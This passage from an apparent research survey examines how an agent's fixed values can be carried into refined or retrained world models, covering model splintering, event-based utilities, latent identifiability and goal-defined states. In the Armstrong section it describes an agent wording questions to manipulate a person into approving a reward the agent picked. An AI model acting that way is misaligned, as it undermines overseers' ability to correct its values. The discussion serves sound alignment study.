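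### When "spoiled" splits in two

Values can be harder to translate into a refined model than into a model of a longer corridor. Suppose a new model of the food store divides "spoiled" into "rotten" and "fermented but edible". Sound food turns into each with probability 0.05 per step, and neither changes after that. In both states, the lamp is green with probability 0.3.

If we swap "rotten" and "fermented" throughout the new model, every probability stays the same. De Blanc's total depends only on these probabilities, so for any map that makes fermented food worth 0.7 and rotten food worth 0.2, there is an equally good map that swaps those values. We therefore can't tell which food is edible by comparing the models' dynamics.

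If the dynamics do differ, they can favour one map for reasons that have nothing to do with food. We can compare a map that sends fermented food to "spoiled" with one that sends it to "sound". In both cases, rotten food goes to "spoiled", and the reverse map splits evenly wherever two new states share an old one. The total mismatch depends on how fermented food affects the lamp:

| Chance of green with fermented food | Mismatch if it maps to "spoiled" | Mismatch if it maps to "sound" |
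|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 2.06 |
| 0.6 | 1.63 | 1.47 |

With the first lamp, the better of these two maps gives fermented food a value of 0, and with the second lamp, the better map gives it a value of 1, even though the food is equally edible in both cases. A full search might find a map that beats both, but it would still use only the lamp and the transition probabilities.

The test for fixed values does give an answer here: fermented food must keep the value of 0 that all spoiled food had, just as stale food had to keep its value of 1. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an encyclopedia entry on how values should respond to new theories, recommends much the same default. If something we value turns out to be made of parts, those parts should inherit its value. For example, a person who values warmth should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of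 particles.

The entry also describes a harder case, in which someone has valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. After learning that they are physically different, this person might keep valuing both or change their mind about one. Fermented food is a similar case. The designer probably gave spoiled food a value of 0 because people could not eat it, but they can eat fermented food. The utility function contains only the 0 and not the reason for it, so no translation of the function can take the reason into account.

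### Values defined at a high level

Some changes of model seem to leave values unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, which describe tables and chairs instead of atoms. Because we don't define our values at the low level, we can keep them when our knowledge of that level changes radically. When physicists discovered quantum mechanics, for example, people did not have to rethink whether they liked furniture.

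In the food store, the agent might replace "food spoils with probability 0.1 per step" with a detailed model of bacteria that has billions of states. If each of those states still counts as either sound or spoiled, the agent can apply its old values without searching for a map. The argument works when the new low-level states determine the old high-level ones and the agent still uses the high-level description to evaluate states. It doesn't help with fermented food, because there the high-level description itself changed. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge in a footnote that they would also like to be able to say what happens to values when the high level shifts radically.

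Keeping the old description is an important part of translating values to a new model. Wei Dai's essay *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) describes a hypothetical robot that collects spare change around a house, using a world model of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes objects with shapes and colours as input, so it returns an error and the robot crashes. The coins still exist as arrangements of particles, but the robot has no rule for recognising which arrangements are coins.

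Dai thinks people avoid this problem by keeping their everyday world models and values, and adding rules for consulting physics when it helps them predict something. They therefore never have to decide exactly which movements of particles constitute pain. Dai calls this "rather clever" but doubts it would work in a future where people have many running copies or merge into group minds, because even the everyday category of a person would then break down.

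### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, studies how such categories stop working. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI trained on images of people. Smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and the others have "sad", and the reward initially depends on these labels. The AI then gains the ability to change the text and starts producing images of unsmiling people labelled "happy". Expression and label had always matched before, so the old model didn't have to distinguish them. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the two stop matching.

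His *Technical model refinement formalism* makes the idea more precise. A model consists of a set of features, a set of environments (possible combinations of those features) and a probability distribution over the environments. A refinement comes with a map q, which takes some of the new environments onto the old ones and covers every old one. If R is the old reward function, a refactoring is a new reward function R\* that agrees with it wherever q applies:

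R\*(e) = R(q(e))

This is the same requirement as keeping the old verdicts. It does not constrain R\* where q does not apply, so Armstrong looks for refactorings that are natural or simple. The reward splinters if there is no natural refactoring or more than one.

The value this gives fermented food depends on what "spoiled" used to cover. If the store sometimes contained fermented food and the old model classed it as spoiled, q maps it to "spoiled" and its value must be 0. If no food had ever fermented there, q may not cover it. In the old data, all sound food was both fresh-tasting and safe to eat, and all spoiled food was neither, so rewarding freshness and rewarding safety are both natural refactorings. They give fermented food different values because it is safe but sour, so the reward has splintered.

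New features do not always splinter the reward. Armstrong's *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI whose reward depends on people clicking "I'm happy with that interaction". The AI later notices that people who click almost always smile too. The reward could now refer to either clicks or smiles, but this makes little difference while the two go together. The reward splinters only when the AI encounters people who smile but leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random. Later learning can also reunite conflicting rewards if the AI finds a more general feature, such as human approval, that explains both.

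Armstrong suggests detecting splintering by collecting simple reward functions that fit the labelled data, then comparing how well the agent could do by maximising each one separately and by maximising a weighted mix. Suppose the agent in the food store can either keep the cooling on, which leaves the food sound with probability 0.6 and rotten otherwise, or ferment everything. Cooling scores 0.6 on both freshness and safety, while fermenting scores 0 on freshness and 1 on safety. The best separate scores are 0.6 for freshness and 1 for safety, which average 0.8. The best score on an even mix is 0.6, from cooling, so the gap is 0.2. If the agent could not ferment food, the two rewards would always agree and the gap would be 0.

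An agent that finds a large gap can act cautiously or ask for help. A cautious agent could score each action by the lowest value any candidate reward gives it, which here favours cooling. But caution can be wasteful if the designer only ever wanted safety, so asking seems better while someone is available to answer.

Asking a person becomes risky once the agent can predict how its wording will affect the answer. "May I serve food that has gone sour?" and "May I save this food from the bin?" might get different replies about the same jar. An agent that knows this can choose its own reward and word the question so that a person approves it. Armstrong proposes training the agent on examples of manipulative and honest questions. However, he concedes that a sufficiently capable agent could also predict and influence that training, and would at some point have to extend the values using its own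 judgement. A translation rule was supposed to avoid relying on that judgement.

### Preferences over events

De Blanc and Armstrong both start with a function on complete states or environments. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that an agent doesn't need one. The agent can assign values directly to events, such as "the food has spoiled", without describing the rest of the world. Demski draws on Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, in which a world is an event so specific that it settles every question, and no such events need exist. High-level things like tables have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers both from experience.

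The values have to stay consistent when an event splits into parts. If A and B cannot both happen, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)]

This suits an agent that keeps refining its model, because it can assign a value to "spoiled" now and split the category later without its utility function becoming undefined. But the equation doesn't determine the values of the new categories. If 80% of spoiled food is rotten and 20% is fermented, a value of 0 for "spoiled" requires only that 0.8 × U(rotten) + 0.2 × U(fermented) = 0. Both could be worth 0, or fermented food could be worth 1 and rotten food −0.25.

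An event's value can also change when only the probabilities change. If half of all spoiled food turns out to be fermented, the second assignment makes "spoiled" worth 0.375 instead of 0. Demski accepts this, since the theory is designed not to distinguish utility from expected utility. But the distinction matters for fixed values, because a change in the value of "spoiled" could mean that the agent has learned something about food or that its standard has shifted, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

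Demski also argues that events make some preferences easier to compute. Suppose an agent gains 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and loses 10 if it never does. A program that reads a complete history of the world day by day can't confirm that the button stays unpressed forever, so it can't always compute the utility. But the agent can assign a probability to eventually pressing the button, and lower that probability each day it doesn't.

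A reviewer of the essay pointed out that this doesn't always work. If the button gets pressed only when some randomly chosen program halts, nobody can compute the probability that it will be pressed. The reviewer agreed that changing ontologies are a problem for utility functions on physical states, but thought the essay offered only "some hint of a solution". A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its events and how observations change their values. This seems right, because splitting "spoiled" requires a rule for valuing the parts, and the consistency equation is too weak to determine those values.

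### More capable agents have finer states

An agent may start to distinguish more situations because it has gained memory, as well as because it has new data. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) works out which situations an agent of limited capacity can tell apart. The original theorem concerns simple machines that read strings of symbols. Two beginnings of a string count as the same state if no ending would make the machine treat them differently.

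Nixon replaces the endings with controllers, small programs that choose actions and have at most m memory states. Two histories are equivalent if the probabilities of future observations, up to a fixed horizon, are the same after both, whichever controller takes over. Merging equivalent histories gives an abstraction that reproduces everything any controller in the family would observe. Nixon proves that no abstraction of histories does this with fewer groups, and that this one is unique up to relabelling.

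This resembles the earlier uniqueness result for predictive models, except that the answer now depends on the observer. Nixon also proves that adding controllers to the family can split groups but never merge them. For example, suppose rotten and fermented food differ only in how they smell after warming. A controller with one memory state, no clock and no randomness repeats the same action forever, so it can warm the food or smell it, but not both. Rotten and fermented food are therefore the same state for every such controller, but a controller with a second memory state can tell them apart.

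Nixon measured the effect on Tiger, a standard test problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the agent can listen for it or open a door. With a horizon of four steps, there are 31 possible histories. Controllers with one memory state and no clock divide them into 11 groups. Adding either a second memory state or a clock raises this to 16. With a horizon of ten steps, there are 2,047 histories, which controllers divide into 56 groups without a clock and 1,024 with one. The clock made no difference on small grid worlds, so more capacity does not always produce finer states.

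For goals that depend only on what the agent observes and does, Nixon proves that a clocked controller has exactly the same expected score in the merged model as in the original. Planning with the merged model matched the best original score in every exact test, but it saved no time. At ten steps on Tiger, it took about 20 minutes, compared with about one second for planning with the original model. For rewards on hidden states, Nixon has only an approximate guarantee, which can be arbitrarily weak if the reward depends on distinctions that barely affect the observations. Whether fermented food is edible could easily be such a distinction.

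This result is encouraging for translation. When an agent gains capacity and can still run all its old controllers, every new group lies inside exactly one old group and can inherit that group's value. The agent therefore doesn't have to search for φ, and no old value changes. But rotten and fermented food both inherit a value of 0, and the agent's greater capacity gives it no reason to raise either.

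### Keeping the old distinctions

This suggests that, to refine its model safely, an agent should accept a new model only if every new state belongs to one old state. Each new state then takes the old one's value, as in Armstrong's refactorings. After several refinements, the agent applies the maps from new states to old ones in turn until it reaches the states on which the designer defined U. In some cases natural latents would guarantee that such a map exists. Exact maps add no error, but if each map misclassifies 2% of situations, ten replacements could misclassify up to 20%.

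Under the rule, a designer can still give fermented food its own value. The new model has a separate state for it, so the designer can change that number and leave the others alone. Doing so changes the values, but the change is visible and deliberate, unlike the 0.503 that the corridor's middle cell would inherit. Someone has to review the new distinctions, though, and a model that learns quickly may produce far more of them than anyone can check.

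The rule also forbids some models that the agent ought to accept. A better model might drop an old distinction instead of refining it, as a quantum model does if it has no clearly defined atoms. A commenter on Dai's essay argued that this is much harder to deal with than learning that something is not fundamental. If warmth consists of moving particles, a person who values warmth can still find it in the world. Someone who valued the approval of a god and then stopped believing in one has nothing to translate the old value into.

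Arbital's entry compares two ways a confused agent could settle such a question. The agent could erase the value, or attach it to whatever in the new model is closest to the old idea. Both results are consistent, so the agent can't choose between them on grounds of consistency. The entry favours keeping the value, partly because an agent that discards every value whose original description was wrong could end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. Dai is less confident and suggests that there may be no principled way to translate human values into the terms of physics.

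Keeping the old model just for evaluation, like the old encoder discussed earlier, would keep the verdicts stable, but they might no longer measure anything the designer cares about. Suppose the food in the store turns out to be in sealed tins and never spoils. The lamp shows green with probability 0.8 while its wiring is dry and 0.3 once the wiring is damp, and dry wiring becomes damp with probability 0.1 per step and never dries out. The old model would still assign an expected worth of 0.727 after a first green lamp, although the food is certainly sound.

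De Blanc's method would do no better. The new states "dry" and "damp" have the same probabilities as the old "sound" and "spoiled", so mapping dry to sound and damp to spoiled gives a mismatch of 0. He requires this result, because one of his conditions is that two models with the same structure must map onto each other exactly. A reward on predictions, which is supposed to hold in every ontology, would also follow the lamp. In each case the agent would work to keep the wiring dry, and someone would have to open a tin to discover the mistake, because the lamp readings could not reveal it.

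## Do the data determine a model's internal states?

Values are harder to translate the more a new model's states can differ from the old ones. If retraining always produced the same states, the agent could keep its utility function unchanged. If retraining only rotated the states, the agent would just have to find the rotation. If it could rearrange them arbitrarily, the agent would need examples from the whole state space. Researchers call latent states identifiable if the data and the training objective determine them up to a stated ambiguity, such as a rotation.

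### Why nonlinear latents are not unique

Without extra assumptions, the data do not determine a model's internal states. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* that a second model's latents can be an arbitrary transformation of the first's and still produce exactly the same observations, because the second model undoes the transformation before it generates each observation. Even with unlimited data and computing power, no one could tell which model is right.

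Fixing the distribution of the latents doesn't determine which latent values represent which situation. Suppose there are two independent latents, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and we plot them as a point on a plane. We then rotate each point around the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin, with half a turn at distance 1 and a full turn at distance 2. The distribution is circularly symmetric, so it doesn't change. But (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0) moves to (0, 0.5), while (2, 0) returns to where it started. If utility equals the first coordinate, it changes from 1 to −1 in the first situation and from 0.5 to 0 in the second, and stays at 2 in the third.

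### Recovery up to a rotation

We saw earlier that rotating LeWorldModel's internal states does not change its training loss. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) ask when rotations are the only changes with this property. LeJEPA is the training method that LeWorldModel extends to actions. Both use the same Gaussian term, but LeJEPA trains the encodings of related observations, such as two nearby video frames, to be similar, whereas LeWorldModel is trained to predict the next encoding.

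In the world they study, N independent latents, written together as z, change gradually:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is fresh Gaussian noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a latent's successive values. The learner receives only g(z), where g is an unknown and possibly very nonlinear function. Let h(z) be the encoder's output for true latents z. Training minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) having a standard Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues prove that the lowest possible loss is 2(1 − ρ)N, and that an encoder reaches it only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

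The proof splits each output of the encoder into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has correlation ρ from one observation to the next, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³, and parts of different degrees are uncorrelated. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear output adds 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 to the loss. An output with half its variance in the linear part and half in the quadratic part has a correlation of 0.855, so it adds 0.29. Any nonlinearity, including the twist described above, therefore raises the loss. The loss is lowest when every output is linear, and the Gaussian constraint then requires the outputs to form a rotation or reflection.

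A second theorem covers worlds in which the latents are independent, keep the same distribution over time, and change by a deterministic step plus independent noise. In such a world, training can guarantee linear recovery only if the latents are Gaussian. Alignment favours whichever function of a latent changes most slowly, and that function is linear only when the latent is Gaussian. For a single latent with another distribution, the slowest function still either always rises or always falls, so the learner can recover the order of the latent's values but not their spacing.

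Gaussian latents are not quite sufficient, however. Klindt and colleagues credit Siddharth Ancha with a counterexample in which a latent changes sign at every step while it lies between −1 and 1. The latent stays Gaussian but does not follow the equation above, and the recovery theorem does not cover it.

Real training never reaches the optimum exactly. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the best loss for outputs with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the covariance of the outputs is from the standard one. Then for some Q,

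average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ ÷ (2ρ(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.018 ÷ 0.18 = 0.1, and the bound is 0.1 + 0.15² ≈ 0.12. Each latent has a variance of 1, so with two latents the error is at most about 6% of the total variance. Once we know the rotation, a utility function that changes by at most L per unit of distance has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.35L.

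The bound gets worse when successive states are nearly alike. At ρ = 0.99, the same δ and ε give a bound of 1.83, which is useless when the total variance is 2. An agent with a fast camera therefore has to train much closer to the optimum to get the same guarantee.

### What survives a rotation

Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning with the learned states gives the same expected cost and the same best plan as planning with the true latents, provided that rotating the state never changes the cost. Taken literally, this condition allows a cost to depend on the state only through its distance from the origin, which measures how far the situation is from average. Few designers would want such a cost. The distance to a freshly encoded goal image is more useful. As we saw with LeWorldModel, rotation doesn't change this distance, although it can change a single coordinate.

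Suppose the two latents are the humidity and temperature of the food store, measured in standard deviations from their averages, and that a camera image reveals both. The first model encodes a situation as (humidity, temperature). A designer who wants humid air assigns high utility to a high first coordinate. Retraining then rotates the states by 90 degrees, so the new model encodes the same situation as (−temperature, humidity). The unchanged utility function now assigns high utility to cold air, regardless of humidity.

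The designer could instead supply an image of a humid, cool store, which the first model encodes as (1, −1), and let utility fall with distance from that encoding. A store with humidity 0.5 and temperature −1 is 0.5 away. The new model encodes the goal image as (1, 1) and that store as (1, 0.5), so they are still 0.5 apart. The designer has to keep the image and encode it again with each new model, because in the new model the old numbers (1, −1) describe a dry, cool store.

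Re-encoded examples can mark a goal, but they can also help the designer translate utility functions from the old model to the new one. If both models recover the latents up to rotation, a single rotation maps every old state to the corresponding new one. We can find that rotation by encoding the same images with both models. N images are enough for N latents if their states are linearly independent, so a model with 192 latents could need as few as 192 images in the ideal case. The designer can then translate any utility function, including "first coordinate high". This seems to me the main benefit of identifiability for fixed values, since it reduces finding a translation to a linear fit.

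Some other costs that Klindt and colleagues list as safe are safe only within one model. One is a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, with weights "specified in the learned coordinates". Planning with such a sum is consistent, because the weights always correspond to some preference about the true latents. But that preference depends on the rotation, so the same weights can correspond to a different preference after retraining.

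Another weakness of distances is that they depend on the spread of the training data, because the Gaussian constraint measures each latent in units of that spread. Suppose one store misses the goal by 1 unit of humidity and another by 1.5 units of temperature, so the first is closer. If a new policy collects data with twice the spread in temperature, retraining reduces the second store's distance to 0.75, which makes it the closer one. Re-encoding the goal image with the retrained model does not correct this. The designer would also have to fit the change of scale, again from images that both models have encoded.

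### A simulated arm

When Klindt and colleagues scrambled Gaussian latents with a nonlinear function, a linear map from the learned states recovered the latents with an R² above 0.999 for up to 2,048 latents. With 4,096 latents, R² fell to 0.66, but increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 restored it to 0.999. The failure therefore came from batches that were too small, not from a limit in the theory.

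They then trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, R² reached 0.95. When the images came from an arm moving towards goals, a linear function of the joint angles never explained more than half of the variation in the internal states. The states often still contained information about the joints, since a linear readout recovered one of them with an R² of 0.87. Refitting a readout for that joint might work fairly well, but distances to a goal image would depend heavily on whatever else was in the states.

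The goal-directed data broke several assumptions at once (the two joints also moved at different speeds, for example), so we can't attribute the whole drop to the distribution. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by something like a random walk. This is awkward for an agent with values, because the better it pursues them, the more its data resemble the goal-directed data.

The theorem also assumes that the encoder has as many outputs as the world has latents, but nobody knows the number of latents in advance. In a world with eight latents, an encoder with fewer outputs kept some directions in the latent space and dropped the rest. Klindt and colleagues leave open what determines which directions it keeps. If two training runs kept different directions, a utility function that depended on a direction only one of them kept could not be translated to the other.

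### When one observation is not enough

These theorems do not cover partial observability. For h(z) to equal Qz, the encoder has to undo g, so each observation must reveal the whole latent state. We assumed this in the humidity example, but the food store's lamp does not reveal the whole state.

One remedy, as in delay embedding, is to treat a window of readings as a single observation. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) proves that this works for the point on a circle. *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) applies an exact test for linear systems to world models. If the state x moves to Ax at each step and the sensor shows Cx, then n readings determine an n-dimensional state if and only if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. For the circle, the rows are (1, 0) and (cos w, −sin w), so the rank is 2 unless the point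 makes a half or full turn per step.

The nonlinear case is less well understood, and randomness makes it harder. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) also requires a good model to recover all the information about the state, but considers only deterministic dynamics and observations. When observations are random, an encoder could at best recover a belief about the state, which need not be Gaussian.

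Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, study a partially observable setting in which the agent knows the possible actions and observations but not the number of hidden states. The agent acts at random and estimates a table of joint probabilities of past and future observations, which contains the same information as the system-dynamics matrix. Factoring the table gives a predictive state, which determines the hidden states up to an unknown invertible matrix. The method finds that matrix using actions whose transition matrices are invertible. For these actions, the agent can separate observation probabilities from transition probabilities and recognise a hidden state by its observation probabilities.

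With unlimited data, the method recovers groups of hidden states, where the states in each group have the same observation probabilities under all of those actions. If every state has a different set of probabilities, the method recovers the entire POMDP except for the names of its states. In a food store where spoiled food has some chance of being replaced at each step, a designer could assign a value of 1 to "the hidden state in which the lamp is green most often". That description would refer to sound food after every retraining. But if fresh and stale food have the same lamp probabilities, the method recovers only the group that contains both.

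Shaw and colleagues prove that no method can do better with this kind of data. Their example has three cells in a row and resembles the float-and-reset system described earlier. Only the left-hand cell shows a 1, so the middle and right-hand cells look the same. In one model, a float moves the agent from the middle cell to the left with probability 0.5. In the other, the probability is 0.475, because this model's "middle" is a mixture of 95% the first model's middle cell and 5% its right-hand cell. Every sequence of actions gives the same observation probabilities in both models. But after one float from the left-hand cell, the chance of being in the middle is 0.5 in the first model and 0.526 in the second. If the middle cell has utility 1, the agent's expected utility depends on which model it learned.

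A model can predict observations correctly and still have the wrong transition and observation probabilities. In their experiments, expectation-maximisation, a standard older method, consistently learned such models.

In another experiment, hidden states carried a fixed value better than predictions did. The designer wanted the agent to stay in the middle of a hallway, where the readings were most ambiguous. A reward based on observations could not distinguish an agent in the middle from an agent that didn't know where it was, because both cases give the same mixture of readings. A reward based on the recovered hidden state produced the right behaviour once the agent had enough data.

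The method requires as many core tests as hidden states. The loading corridor has ten hidden states but only five core tests, so the agent could not use this method to determine whether it was carrying a load.

### Actions and tasks

Training can also determine the effects of actions if we again assume that each observation reveals the whole state. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) considers latents that follow z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where a is the action. It proves that training recovers both the latents and the average effects of actions, up to one shared rotation, if two conditions hold.

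One condition is that the least predictable latent is more predictable than any nonlinear function of the others. Suppose the current state and action predict 90% of the variance of temperature and 85% of the variance of humidity. The best nonlinear alternative is a quadratic function of temperature, which is 0.9² = 81% predictable. This is below 85%, so the condition holds. If humidity were only 70% predictable, the condition would fail, and the encoder might learn a distorted mixture instead of humidity. The encoder may therefore fail to recover fast-changing latents, even if they are the ones the designer cares about.

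The other condition is that the agent's actions vary even when the state is the same. Otherwise we can't tell from the data what a different action would have done. Zhang and colleagues show that as this variation shrinks, errors about rarely tried actions can grow in inverse proportion.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in world models trained on expert demonstrations of pushing a block to a target. An expert who is far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict the next image with little use of the action. The models then planned badly when the task was to avoid the block, although the training data contained each position and each movement separately. Similar failures occurred across several kinds of models and tasks, even when the researchers supplied the true state variables instead of images. Recovering the right states is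 therefore not enough to evaluate plans correctly, because the model may be wrong about which state will follow even if the values are right for each state.

Zheng and colleagues try only to separate the latents that matter for a task, such as the positions of nearby cars, from those that do not, such as billboards along the road. They prove that penalizing the use of unnecessary latents can achieve this without assuming Gaussian latents or a particular form of dynamics. Their result also requires each observation to reveal the whole latent state. The separation keeps the billboards out of the relevant part, but the theorem is not meant to recover each relevant latent separately, so a utility function on that part may still need translating.

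### Recovering a model from behaviour

We can also study what an agent's choices reveal about its model without examining its internal states. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment.

Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe its first action. Suppose we want to know the chance that sound food spoils in one step, which is 0.1. We ask the agent to make the food spoil either at most k times in 100 trials or more than k times. When k is small, the second outcome is more likely, and a competent agent aims for it. The agent switches to the first when k is around 10, so we can infer the probability from the switching point.

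Suppose the agent's success rate is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for goals with up to n sub-goals. The estimate of a transition probability P is then off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.1, n = 201 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.032. An agent competent only at goals for the next step reveals nothing. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate models on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

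This means two sufficiently competent agents must approximately agree about the dynamics, however different they are inside. But the recovered model uses the states the questioner used to describe the goals. The theorem does not show that the agent has a separate internal state for spoiled food, or where to find one, so we cannot use it to identify what to attach values to.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and allows agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below ½. The result holds even when all states look the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true hidden states. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In the food store, someone would have to open the door and count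 how often the food spoiled. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

Even where no theorem applies, separately trained networks might end up with similar internal states. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge towards a shared statistical model of reality. If the convergence were strong enough, values could transfer from one model to another with little translation.

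Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise the usual similarity scores. They corrected the scores by using random permutations to estimate how much similarity to expect by chance. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared. Different networks still tended to represent the same items as similar to a given item, but the distances between those items were not consistent across networks in the same way.

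The dispute is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the trend in overall geometry, because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the maximum similarity over the networks' layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures of neighbours and of overall geometry differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the reported alignment may reflect spurious correlations rather than a shared representation of the world.

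Most of this evidence comes from vision and language models. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that predict the effects of actions. One of its tests is stitching, which connects parts of different networks to see whether their internal states are interchangeable. Stitching is more relevant to fixed values than similarity scores are, because a reward head trained on one model would have to work on another's states.

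If networks match only in which images are neighbours, a designer could still keep a set of labelled images, re-encode them with each new model, and give any new situation the average value of its ten nearest labelled images. This rule doesn't require exact distances to match, only the nearest images. But the overlap can be far above chance and still be too small for this purpose. With 1,000 images, two random sets of ten would share 0.1 neighbours on average. Sharing three would be strong evidence that the networks are similar, but the other seven could still change the assigned value.

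## Can states be chosen before values are?

Identifiability results assume that latents already exist and that a learner recovers them. A designer then assigns values to them. Several researchers think this order is wrong, at least for people and animals. They think an agent divides the world into states partly according to what it cares about, so some valuing happens before anyone assigns a number to a state.

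### States defined by a goal

*States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) defines states in terms of goals. An experience is a finite sequence of observations and actions, which earlier sections called a history. A goal is a preference order over probability distributions of experiences. Given any two distributions, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A telic state, from the Greek *telos* ("end"), is a set of distributions among which the agent is indifferent.

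A later paper, *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025), illustrates this with six routes from a house to a park. If you only want to reach the park, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, they split into routes that pass the café and routes that don't, even though the streets haven't changed.

This differs from inferring a hidden state. More lamp readings usually make an agent surer whether its food is sound, but Amir and colleagues point out that more observations don't necessarily make it surer of its telic state. They also don't expect telic states to approximate the true structure of the world. Telic states discard whatever is irrelevant to the goal, so they may not be Markov, and an agent that acts on them may do worse than one that acts on a full belief.

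Telic states do well on one part of the test for fixed values. Retraining a world model cannot change them, because they are defined only by observations, actions and the preference order. But this means that values on telic states are values on experience, which fail in the same way as values on observations when someone paints the lamp or replaces the sensor. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that they take the sets of observations and actions as given, so their account of where states come from still depends on the agent's senses.

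### Rats choosing between two wells

Amir and colleagues applied the idea to data from an existing experiment. A rat sniffed an odour at a central port, then poked its nose into one of two wells for sugar water. One odour meant that only the left well would deliver it, another that only the right would, and a third that either would. In each block of trials, one well gave a bigger drop or a shorter wait than the other, and the better side changed between blocks without any signal.

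They assumed that each rat's goal was to maximise a weighted sum, divided by the length of the experience:

β₁ × (big drops − small drops) + β₂ × (short waits − long waits) + β₃ × (right pokes − left pokes)

Two experiences belong to the same telic state if they have the same length and the same score. If the weights are 0.6, 0.8 and 0, four extra big drops and three extra short waits each add 2.4 to the score, so two experiences that differ only in this way share a state. If the rat then cares only about drop size, the weights become 1, 0 and 0, and the two experiences belong to different states.

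The researchers chose the weights that gave each rat's behaviour the highest score, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. For comparison, they did the same for simulated rats that received the same odours but chose wells at random. The real rats had significantly larger weights on big drops and short waits, but not on the right-hand side. They also reached higher scores. In one rat, reaction times were longer in higher telic states but had no consistent relation to the number of trials completed.

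This is weak evidence that goals shape a rat's states. With this fitting rule, the best weights point in the direction of the average differences. A rat that averaged 0.3 on the first difference and 0.4 on the second would get weights of 0.6 and 0.8 whatever it wanted. The weights therefore describe what the rat obtained, and the comparison with random choices shows that its choices helped it do so. Only the reaction times bear on how the rat might represent its situation, and the paper shows them for a single animal.

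### States that stay reachable when goals shift

An agent with limited resources may be unable to act on the states its goal defines. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, call a set of telic states controllable if the agent can reach every one of them through a series of policy changes, each small enough that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one stays below a limit.

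Their example is an agent that takes 30 random steps along a line from position 0. Its goal is to finish between 1 and 3 and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1. It treats the chances of these two outcomes as different only if they differ by at least 0.1. This gives three telic states: policies that favour the good region, policies that favour the bad one, and policies in between. Each policy change is limited to 1 bit per step.

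They report that the agent can reach all three states at first, but that moving the centre of the good region from 2 to 2.5 puts the best state out of reach. Their algorithm then adds an intermediate state around a policy the agent can reach, and from there the agent can reach the best state again.

The reported numbers do not seem to follow from the paper's formulas. By those formulas, a policy whose steps have a mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.5 requires only 0.46 bits. It finishes in the moved region with probability 0.29 and in the bad one with probability 0.08, which already puts it in the best state. The reported intermediate policy moves 1.37 per step on average, which would carry the agent to about 41. The example therefore illustrates the algorithm but is poor evidence that it works.

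The algorithm refines the states by returning a new goal that ranks the intermediate state above the starting state and below the best one. Policies that the agent used to regard as equally good now differ in rank, so the refinement has changed the agent's values. An ordinary reinforcement learner could leave the reward alone and record in its value function that the intermediate state is a useful step towards a better one. The telic framework has only one preference order, so it is hard to separate what the agent wants from what helps it get there.

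Amir and colleagues go further and suggest that agents should prefer goals that produce controllable states, other things being equal. This preference might help explain where an animal's goals come from, but it would give an agent built to serve someone else's values a reason to drop a goal because it is difficult.

### Values left over in the division of possibilities

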